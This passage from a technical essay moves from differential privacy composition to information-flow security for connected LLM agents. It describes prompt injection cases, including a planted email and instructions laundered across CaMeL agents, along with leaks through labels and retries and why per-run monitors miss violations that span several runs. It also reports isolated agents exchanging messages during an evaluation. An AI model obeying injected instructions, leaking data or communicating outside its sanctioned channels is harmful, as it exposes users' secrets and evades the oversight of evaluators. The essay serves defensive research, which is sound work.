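ε\* = ε √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 pure releases at ε = 0.1, with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05. The total is about 6.3 instead of 10.

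Randomized response, a mechanism that reports a single secret bit, shows why the total is smaller. With ε = 0.1, it reports the bit truthfully with probability 52.5 percent and otherwise reports the opposite. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much likelier the output is under the true data than under the alternative. A truthful report has a loss of 0.1 and a false one a loss of −0.1, so the losses mostly cancel. After 100 independent reports, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. It reaches 10 only if all 100 reports are truthful, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸. The first term of the formula covers random fluctuations, which grow with the square root of *k*, and the second covers the average loss, which grows in proportion to *k*.

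Basic composition gives a smaller total ε when there are few releases. With the same ε and δ′ per release as before, advanced composition gives a smaller total only from 35 releases onwards, but for 1,000 releases its total is 27 instead of 100.

Designers usually choose the total ε first and then calculate the ε allowed for each query. If a hospital wants to publish 100 counts with a total ε of 1, basic composition allows 0.01 for each, so the noise has an average size of 100. With δ′ at one in a million, advanced composition allows about 0.018 for each, and the average size of the noise falls to about 54.

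### The exact total, and why it is hard to compute

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the best possible bound. They proved that randomized response is the worst case. Someone who sees only its output can simulate any other mechanism with the same ε on any given pair of neighbours, so no other mechanism reveals more. For *k* pure mechanisms with the same ε, the exact total for a given δ_*g* is the smallest ε_*g* that satisfies

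(1 + e^ε)^(−*k*) Σ_*i* C(*k*, *i*) max(e^(*i*ε) − e^(ε_*g* + (*k* − *i*)ε), 0) ≤ δ_*g*.

Here *i* is the number of truthful reports, from 0 to *k*, and C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which reports are truthful. For the 100 releases, the formula gives about 4.8.

If the mechanisms have different values of ε, the formula has a term for every subset of them, which means more than 10³⁰ terms for 100 mechanisms. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that computing the exact total is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. A program can still approximate it efficiently. In one of their comparisons, advanced composition gave totals about 30 to 40 percent above the optimum.

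This optimum assumes that we know only each mechanism's ε and δ. Accountants can do better with more detail, and most current methods track more about the privacy loss:

- *Rényi differential privacy* bounds an average that gives extra weight to large losses. For a fixed weighting, these bounds add up.
- *Gaussian differential privacy* compares a mechanism with one that adds normally distributed noise and describes it by a parameter μ. The total is √(μ₁² + … + μ_*k*²), so 100 releases at μ = 0.1 have a total of μ = 1.
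- Numerical methods calculate the distribution of the total loss directly.

A mechanism may also satisfy several (ε, δ) guarantees at once, such as one with a small ε and another with a small δ. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) shows how to compose such mechanisms exactly.

### Choosing the budget along the way

These theorems require every ε to be fixed in advance, but analysts often don't know what they will want to ask. After seeing a rough first result, they may want a more accurate answer to a follow-up question. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two tools for this. A *filter* stops the analysis before a release would push the total privacy loss over a fixed limit. An *odometer* reports an upper bound on the privacy loss so far.

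Under basic composition, the filter only has to add up the parameters, and the bound is the same whether the analyst fixes them in advance or chooses them along the way. The advanced formula, however, is no longer valid if the analyst chooses them after seeing earlier outputs. It bounds the privacy loss at the end of a fixed schedule, but an adversary can track how much more likely the outputs are under one dataset than under its neighbour, and stop when the loss happens to be high. According to *DDUO* (2021), the first filters for advanced composition corrected for this with slightly worse constants.

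Whether this flexibility weakens the privacy guarantee depends on the accounting method. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) studies which methods avoid this loss and includes pure and Gaussian differential privacy among them. Rényi differential privacy also has simple, tight filters. A more detailed method, *f*-differential privacy, records the full trade-off between an attacker's false positives and false negatives. Its natural filter would combine the trade-offs so far and stop when the result exceeds the budget, but *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that this can fail to protect privacy unless extra conditions hold. The paper therefore describes Rényi accounting as the state of the art when analysts choose their budgets along the way.

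The number of releases a filter can allow also depends on what it observes. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) construct a process in which each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting a mechanism that reveals the whole database. A filter that observes the selection can stop just before that mechanism runs, and it allows at least 631 releases by their measure, an average that leaves out the luckiest runs. A filter given only the original plan allows at most 1.001. In another process, a filter that also observes the outputs allows at least 415 releases, compared with at most 1.54 for one that observes only the mechanisms. They designed these processes to show how large the gap can be, so ordinary analyses may gain much less from the extra information.

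Filters that react to outputs also need care, because when they stop can reveal something about the data. Taylor and colleagues report that some natural stopping rules based on the actual privacy loss violate differential privacy. In 2025, Pan proposed a filter that combines a pure filter that uses the outputs with an older kind that doesn't.

### Interleaved questions and the hook-up

An interactive mechanism answers a series of questions and can keep a secret state between them. For example, the Sparse Vector Technique checks many statistics against a threshold, and the noise it needs does not depend on how many questions the analyst asks.

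The definition of differential privacy for interactive mechanisms has to cover analysts who choose questions based on earlier answers. Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024), in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*, describe a mechanism that publishes a random number between 1 and about 1/δ, then publishes the whole dataset if the next question is that number. An analyst who fixed the questions in advance would almost certainly miss the number, but an adaptive analyst can copy it. Interactive differential privacy therefore requires everything the analyst sees to be nearly equally likely under any two neighbouring datasets, whatever strategy the analyst uses.

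In concurrent composition, an analyst has access to several interactive mechanisms and may switch between them at any time. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) specifies that the mechanisms don't communicate with each other. But the analyst can use an answer from one mechanism to form a question for another, then use the second answer to form a new question for the first. This creates the same kind of feedback as a hook-up, with the analyst connecting the mechanisms.

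*Concurrent Composition Theorems for Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Zhang, 2023) explains why interleaving questions to two mechanisms is harder to analyze than using the mechanisms in turn. If the analyst finishes with the first mechanism before starting on the second, we can treat the first one's answers as a fixed part of the strategy against the second. When the questions are interleaved, the analyst has no fixed strategy against either mechanism.

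Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, solved the problem for pure differential privacy by extending the simulation argument:

1. Fix two neighbouring datasets and let a secret bit say which one is real.
2. For each mechanism, a simulator gets a single randomized response about the bit. From this alone, it can answer all the analyst's questions with exactly the right probabilities, whatever the analyst's strategy.
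3. The analyst therefore learns no more from the mechanisms than from the *k* randomized responses.
4. The responses exist before the analyst asks anything, so the order of the questions can't increase the privacy loss.

The basic, advanced and optimal theorems therefore still hold with interleaved questions. For positive δ, Vadhan and Wang had only a weaker bound, under which the total δ for ten mechanisms at ε = 0.1 could be about 16 times each mechanism's δ instead of 10 times. Vadhan and Zhang closed this gap, and Lyu independently proved a similar result. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (Haney, Shoemate and colleagues, 2023) then showed that valid filters and odometers for single-answer mechanisms also work for interleaved interactive ones.

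Unlike GNI, differential privacy holds under feedback, partly because it has no high outputs. The adversary sees everything a mechanism sends and chooses the questions it receives. In the modulo-2 version of the parity machines, an accomplice who sees *r* and chooses *q* can learn the secret from A alone, so A fails differential privacy before anyone connects it to B.

The analyst's questions don't change the datasets, whereas messages in a hook-up can carry secret information from one component to another. Henzinger and colleagues come closer to a hook-up by also letting the data change during the interaction. Their adversary sends pairs of messages and tries to guess a hidden bit, which determines which message of each pair the mechanism receives. A checker ensures that the two possible message sequences remain neighbours. Even if the adversary chooses each mechanism's new data after seeing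 all the others' outputs, the total is the same as for single-answer mechanisms with the same parameters.

They apply this to programs built from private components that feed one another. In one histogram program, the inputs to a set of counters depend on the outputs of a Sparse Vector component, and vice versa. The program itself causes no further privacy loss under three conditions:

- It uses the raw data only to create inputs for its private components.
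- Everything it publishes, and every decision about which component to use, depends only on what the components have already released.
- Neighbouring inputs to the program lead to neighbouring inputs for the components.

### When only one mechanism has a person's data

Under parallel composition, each person's data goes to only one of many mechanisms, so the total privacy loss should not grow with the number of mechanisms. Henzinger and colleagues prove that this holds for pure differential privacy even when the data changes along the way, but it can fail when δ is positive.

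In one counterexample, each mechanism fails with probability δ after its first input and announces the failure. A failed mechanism then publishes its next input unchanged. An adversary can start many copies with harmless data, wait for one to fail, and send Alice's record to that copy. If δ is one in a million and the adversary starts a million copies, this works about 63 percent of the time, although at most one copy receives Alice's data. The δ of every copy therefore counts toward the total, including copies that never receive her data.

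### What the sum depends on

The composition theorems require each mechanism to have its own randomness. *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* (2026), which uses concurrent composition to analyze an algorithm for network data, specifies that each mechanism has private randomness and a private state. Suppose two hospital systems accidentally start their noise generators from the same seed. One publishes a noisy count of cancer patients, and the other publishes a noisy count of the same patients excluding Alice. Each count is private on its own, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and reveals whether Alice has cancer. The shared mask caused the same problem for leakage measured in bits.

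The mechanisms also need compatible definitions of neighbouring datasets. *Online Differentially Private Consistent Clustering* (2026) uses a concurrent composition theorem in which the sum applies only to changes that count as neighbouring for every mechanism. Suppose one clinic protects all of a patient's records together with ε = 0.1, while another protects each visit separately with ε = 0.1. If a patient has visited the second clinic 20 times, that clinic's guarantee for all 20 visits together weakens to ε = 2, and the patient's total is 2.1 instead of 0.2.

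Finally, somebody has to track the total ε across organizations, because the combined bound may be far too weak even when each organization limits its own. Steinke writes that separate organizations don't need to coordinate to stop an attacker from combining their releases. This is true in the sense that the combination still has a finite bound, which *k*-anonymity doesn't guarantee. But suppose ten organizations each keep their own account and never exceed ε = 1. An attacker who starts with even odds about Alice can become at most 73 percent sure from any one organization's releases. If all ten hold her data, the total ε is 10, and the limit rises to 99.995 percent.

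No organization has exceeded its own privacy limit, and none of their filters would stop an analyst who uses all ten systems. Vadhan and Zhang use the example of several organizations with separate budgets to motivate concurrent composition. Their theorem shows that interleaving questions doesn't increase the combined privacy loss, but an organization can't use it to find out how much privacy loss the others have allowed.

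To calculate each person's total privacy loss exactly, the organizations would have to find out who appears in more than one dataset, and comparing patient lists can itself violate privacy. They could instead assume that everyone is in every dataset and divide a single privacy budget. Under basic composition, a total budget of ε = 1 would give each of the ten organizations 0.1, so each would have to add ten times as much noise as it would with the full budget.

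## AI systems certified one at a time

Companies now connect AI systems to one another much as they connect databases and computers, but evaluators mostly examine them one at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and verify such agents, notes that most verification work covers the plans of a single agent. It found no general method for verifying a system of agents from facts about its parts.

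An evaluation may cover a model, an agent or a product. The model is the trained network, usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. An agent combines a model with a memory, tools such as a search engine or an email account, and a program that carries out the tool calls the model requests. A product may contain several agents, along with filters and permissions. Evaluating the model alone doesn't establish how the agent will behave, because tools let the agent do things the model can't do by itself, such as email a secret to someone.

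### One-way links and loops between agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives a simple formal model in which users send queries to agents, agents call tools, and agents in a multi-agent system also send messages to each other. We can sort the common arrangements by the direction information moves. In the first, an orchestrator divides a task among subagents.

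| Arrangement | One-way links | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and subagents | a subagent whose reply the orchestrator ignores | any reply that the orchestrator uses in a later call |
| Agents that share a memory or tool | one agent only writes and the other only reads | both agents read and write |
| Agents of different owners that exchange messages | a notice that needs no answer | negotiation, or any series of questions and answers |

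An orchestrator sends tasks to its subagents and receives their answers, so most useful arrangements of agents contain loops. The feedback theorems imply that proving GNI for each agent would not be enough to rule out leaks through these loops, though they don't imply that the loops leak. Agents that share a memory can also leak information through the order in which they write to it, as threads do.

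The real connections may also differ from the planned ones. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security evaluation in July.

### Labels inside one agent

An agent that reads emails or web pages may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize her emails about a project. One email tells the agent to send the top message in her mailbox to an attacker. An agent that obeys reveals a secret and lets untrusted text control its actions. The second failure concerns integrity, which has the same form as secrecy, with untrusted data in place of secrets. Integrity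 requires that untrusted data make no difference to what the agent does.

The FIDES system gives every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. The text counts as untrusted if either document is untrusted. Since nobody can tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, the answer gets the combined labels of everything the model has read.

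Under this rule, a single untrusted email would make all the agent's later actions untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool by name without reading them. A second model, which has no tools, can read the variables and extract what the plan needs. Before each tool call, FIDES checks that only trusted information led to the call and that the recipients are allowed to read the data the call sends.

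Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the effect of a fixed series of steps on the stored data. If two sets of initial data *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same low values, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also have the same low values. Because the steps are fixed, this comparison ignores anything that the choice of steps reveals. Suppose an agent reads a confidential diagnosis and then books a room in either the cardiology or the cancer ward. The booking reveals the diagnosis even though the agent copied nothing. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because noninterference would forbid almost every public action after the agent had read something secret.

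They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and 36 attacker goals. The table gives the number of attacks confirmed as successful by a manual check, and the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked. All the agents used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
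| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack, and FIDES recovered part of the lost usefulness. But the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Outside a benchmark, whoever assigns the labels won't know where the attacks will come from.

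The proof covers one planning loop and its tools. It could include a second agent only as a tool, and it would then assume that the labels on that agent's answers were correct.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a similar system. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any data arrives, and a quarantined model without tools handles untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on the banking tasks.

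They also point out that CaMeL has no proof that its label tracking is sound, and they show how a secret can escape. Their first leak adapts a classic example, which we can write as a program with two variables, *rich* and *temp*:

1. Set *rich* and *temp* to true.
2. If the account balance is above a threshold, set *temp* to false.
3. If *temp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send an email.

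If the balance is high, step 2 sets *temp* to false and marks it as secret. The assignment in step 3 does not run, so *rich* stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out, so anyone watching the inbox learns whether the balance is high.

The second leak comes from a connection inside the agent. CaMeL retries after a failure, and the retry loop is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, so an attacker can extract the whole secret through repeated attempts, much as a Trojan horse could by running the parity machines repeatedly.

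Garby and colleagues' alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents. They prove that, for every program in the language, an observer who can't distinguish two inputs is equally likely to see any given result from either, apart from differences in whether the program ends. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

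If a designer wrote several agents as one LLMbda program, the theorem's guarantee would cover all of them together. The theorem gives no such joint guarantee for agents that run as separate programs. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's result about PINI is a reason for caution, because PINI also tolerates leaks through termination, though it is a different property.

### Approving one action at a time

Many products check each tool call separately, so the unit they assess is even smaller than an agent. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a series of permitted actions can break a rule that covers the whole task.

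In their example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why she is busy. Suppose she is free on both Tuesday and Friday, and the assistant offers Tuesday if her Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting and Friday if it is a confidential job interview. Each offer states only when she is free, but a colleague who knows the pattern learns from a Friday offer that she has an interview on Monday.

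Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor can't detect any violation of this kind if it sees only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Every run complies on its own, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm. The argument applies McLean's observation that secrecy is a property of sets of traces.

They also asked nine language models to judge an example of such a violation. The models approved almost every action when shown each one separately, but flagged the violation when shown both runs together. None of the six commercial or research guardrails they surveyed compares runs.

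In 22 of 60 runs of a live test, an agent combined permitted actions to do something that exceeded the user's consent. This problem is easier to fix because the violation is visible within a single run. A guard that tracked the combination eliminated these violations.

### CaMeL agents that fail together

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL's protection survives when one agent calls another. They studied control-flow integrity, which requires the user's instruction and other trusted information to fix the agent's plan in advance. Untrusted data may only select among branches already in the plan.

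They connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. The attack worked as follows:

1. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack.
2. The database agent fetches the records, in which an attacker has planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. Its planning model never sees the records, so its plan doesn't change. The same is true of the orchestrator.
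3. The orchestrator inserts the summary into its text message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treats the whole message as its user's instruction. Its planning model reads the planted text and adds an email to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that it is hard to avoid. Suppose users can ask any agent to call one tool and pass the result to another. Then any tree of two or more such agents violates control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool has a subagent, it can pass the result down as an instruction. If it has only a parent, it can return the result to the parent, which can include it in the next call.

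The failure resembles McCullough's, but the cause is different. The parity machines fail only when connected in a loop, whereas this attack travels in one direction, from the database to the notification agent. One-way connections preserve GNI but not CaMeL's protection, which depends on an agent's instructions being trustworthy, a condition the orchestrator breaks.

Protecting each agent separately still helps. In five trials, it stopped every attempt at OMNI-Leak, an attack that has to take over the database agent itself.

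### Carrying labels from agent to agent

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each call between agents into an instruction channel, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a data channel, whose contents that model can refer to by name but never reads. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps each value's labels when the value moves to another agent.

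The proof works by substitution. The user's request fixes the orchestrator's plan. Every instruction to a subagent depends only on trusted information, so the subagent's plan is fixed too, and we can insert it where the orchestrator calls the subagent. Repeating this for the whole tree of agents gives one large plan that untrusted data cannot extend.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two is about nine attacks out of 4,745, and the benchmark contains no attacks that adapt to the defence, so the proof is stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL than the experiment. One model resisted every attack without any protection, but the researchers warn against reading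 this as general immunity.

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

The guarantee has several limits:

- Untrusted data can still choose between branches, so a choice of ward could still reveal a diagnosis.
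- The software inherits CaMeL's incomplete tracking, so it may accept an instruction that depends on untrusted data in a way it missed.
- The experiments used no confidentiality policies, so they tested only whether attackers could change the agents' plans.
- The proof covers trees in which each subagent has one parent. Shared memory, messages between equals and more general loops remain open.

Other designs also send information about trust along with messages. *SafeFlow* (2026) carries labels through messages and memory lookups, and blocks actions such as sending data outside unless an explicit rule permits them. A model's own explanation can't remove a label. In *VACS* (2026), each agent has a filter that guarantees the agent's actions meet its rules, provided the other agents' messages meet agreed conditions. The guarantee holds only if the agents act in synchronized rounds.

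Correct labels don't help if their source provides false information. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) studied agents that must present proof of authorization before acting. The checks always rejected invalid proofs, but a compromised agent with the right to sign could make false claims that passed every check. The tasks were artificial, so the experiments don't show how common this would be in practice.

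Labels also tend to spread until they block harmless work, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using groups of agents that divide tasks of 20 tool calls among themselves. An agent that touches sensitive data is labelled sensitive for the rest of the task and passes the label on with its messages.

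With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication. A hierarchy raised it by about 4 points and a ring by about 3. Connecting every agent to every other did not raise it, because no agent had to relay data meant for someone else. However, full connection requires monitoring 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty.

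Designers face a conflict because labels spread least when every agent can talk to every other, but such a network contains the most loops, and multi-CaMeL's proof covers only trees. The conflict may be milder than the simulation suggests, because Gregory and colleagues gave each agent one label for everything it knew, while CaMeL labels each value separately. The simulation also used no language model.

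### Measured leakage across agents

Labels can't prevent a leak if every answer is harmless by itself. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how much an attacker can learn by combining such answers. In one of their examples, the first agent has the name for each customer number, the second has each customer's purchases, and the third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

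They built 119 artificial scenarios, each with a harmful inference and a harmless one that also required several agents. The attacker, always the model Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for which agents to ask and in what order. The agents under attack used one of three models and several defences:

- *Reasoning only*: each agent thinks step by step about the question, using only its own data.
- *Guessing intent*: each agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and wants to find out.
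- *Joint vote*: the agents share their histories of questions and answers, and any one of them can block a reply.

| Model | Defence | Harmful inferences blocked | Harmless inferences completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning only | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | guessing intent | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | joint vote | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning only | 34.1% | 65.9% |
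| Gemini 2.5 Pro | guessing intent | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | joint vote | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | reasoning only | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | guessing intent | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | joint vote | 88.0% | 66.3% |

An inference counts as blocked whenever the attacker gets it wrong, even through its own mistakes. With reasoning only, harmful and harmless inferences failed equally often for the agents that used Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these agents may not have protected the secrets at all.

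Patil and colleagues prefer the joint vote, but it doesn't always do best. With Qwen3-32B, a single agent that voted several times with itself had a slightly better average of the two percentages. With GPT-5, telling each agent which combinations were sensitive and what it had already answered also gave a slightly better average than the joint vote.

These figures are pessimistic because the attacker had a ready-made plan, but a stronger model might carry out that plan more reliably. The experiment is more like the two hospitals with overlapping patients than McCullough's machines, because no agent lost a proven secrecy property and each one handed out its own data freely.

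The joint vote also changes the system, because agents that share their histories now exchange information about customers in a loop. Agents with different owners might not be allowed to share this information, and an attacker who asks under several names could make the shared history useless.

### Boundaries around agents and groups

If an agent can itself contain agents, we need a way to decide where a component ends. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed defining this boundary by information flow. At each moment *t*, he divides the world into the agent's interior *V*, the part of its boundary through which it acts, *A*, the part through which it perceives, *P*, and the environment *E*. Exfiltration is the information about the interior that gets out without passing through the boundary:

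*I*( *P*_(*t*+1), *E*_(*t*+1) ; *V*_*t* | *A*_*t*, *P*_*t*, *E*_*t* ).

Infiltration is the same idea in the other direction. A boundary is perfect if both are zero.

An agent with a perfect boundary may still reveal all its secrets through its actions. The parity machines can have perfect boundaries, since they affect each other and the observer only through their channels. An evaluator who knows the boundary still knows where to look, and Guttman and Rowe's cut principle then limits what can get past it.

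A group of agents does not necessarily have a perfect boundary, even if each member does. Suppose two agents hold the same password and a hidden channel reveals it to outsiders. When we apply the formula to either agent alone, the other is part of the environment, so the environment already contains the password and the exfiltration is zero. If we draw one boundary around both agents, the environment no longer contains the password, and the exfiltration is the whole password. This matters for AI systems because agents often hold copies of the same data or run copies of the same model.

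### What a usable certificate would contain

A certificate that helps someone connect agents has to cover more than the agent's behaviour in a test. For the notification agent, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | separate channels for instructions and data, with labels on every value | proof for trees of CaMeL agents, and tests on five models |
| Assumptions about neighbours | no instruction depends on a tool's output | the same proof |
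| Permitted wiring | calls form a tree, and agents share no memory | the same proof for trees; analogy with GNI for loops |
| Leakage allowance | at most 20 yes-or-no answers drawn from confidential records | theorem about channels |
| Shared parts | the model, memory and source of randomness it has in common with other agents | theorems about shared randomness; analogy with cascades for shared flaws |

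The attack on the three CaMeL agents succeeded because the notification agent relied on an assumption that nothing enforced. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter enforces it on every call. A program can check this assumption while the agents work because, unlike secrecy, it concerns a single run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends contracts that list what each agent assumes and guarantees, but describes adapting them to models whose outputs vary as an open problem.

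*Permitted wiring.* Evaluators need more than a diagram of the connections. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* concludes that they should record separately which messages arrive, which authorizations pass, what the agents propose and what the tools do. A list of permitted neighbours is also only as reliable as the record of what is actually connected, as was true of the accreditation ranges of the 1980s.

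FIDES can limit leakage by restricting an answer about hidden data to yes or no. A channel made of *k* such answers has at most 2^*k* outputs, so its min-capacity is at most *k* bits. This bound holds however the model produces the answers, even if they depend on each other or on shared randomness. But the agent must always answer, because silence would be a third possible output. The bound also doesn't count information leaked through timing.

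Allowing 20 bits to leak would still protect the archive's random 20-digit code fairly well, but 67 yes-or-no answers would be enough to reveal it. Such a limit means little for free text, because a message of 100 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry about 1,660 bits.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes softer labels that estimate how much an output reveals about the data behind it. The estimates could be much lower than these limits, but they would depend on the model's behavior, which an attacker may be able to change. Several agents with access to the same records would also have to share one allowance, as organizations would have to share a privacy budget.

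If two agents draw on the same random numbers, their separate leakage figures may be useless for predicting what they leak together, as in the shared-mask example. If they run on the same model, an injected text that fools one may also fool the other, just as one flaw could defeat two computers with the same operating system. This is only an analogy, and only testing the agents together could show how strong the effect is.

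### Testing the whole system instead

One could avoid these problems by testing the finished system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety isn't compositional, but also gives this approach a formal basis by observing that a group of agents is itself a larger agent. Any method for evaluating one agent therefore applies in principle to the group, and so do the paper's negative results.

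For a fixed system with one owner, testing the whole is the best approach. It can reveal laundered instructions and combined answers without anyone guessing which property the parts should have. The tests have to compare runs, because Pandey and colleagues' scheduling assistant would pass any number of tests that checked each run separately.

Testing whole systems becomes impractical when parts change. Suppose a system has six roles, and each role has its own four candidate agents. There are only 24 agents to examine, but 4⁶ = 4,096 possible systems. Replacing one agent creates a system that nobody has tested, even if the new agent did better than the old one when evaluated alone.

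A composition theorem would let the company replace the agent after checking only that the new one meets the same conditions. Multi-CaMeL offers such a theorem for control-flow integrity in trees, if its interpreter works correctly. For other properties and arrangements, the company would have to retest the whole system after each change.

When agents belong to different owners, there may be no complete system to test. A company might test its purchasing agent before the supplier's agent it will negotiate with exists, and the two companies may be unwilling to show each other how their agents work.
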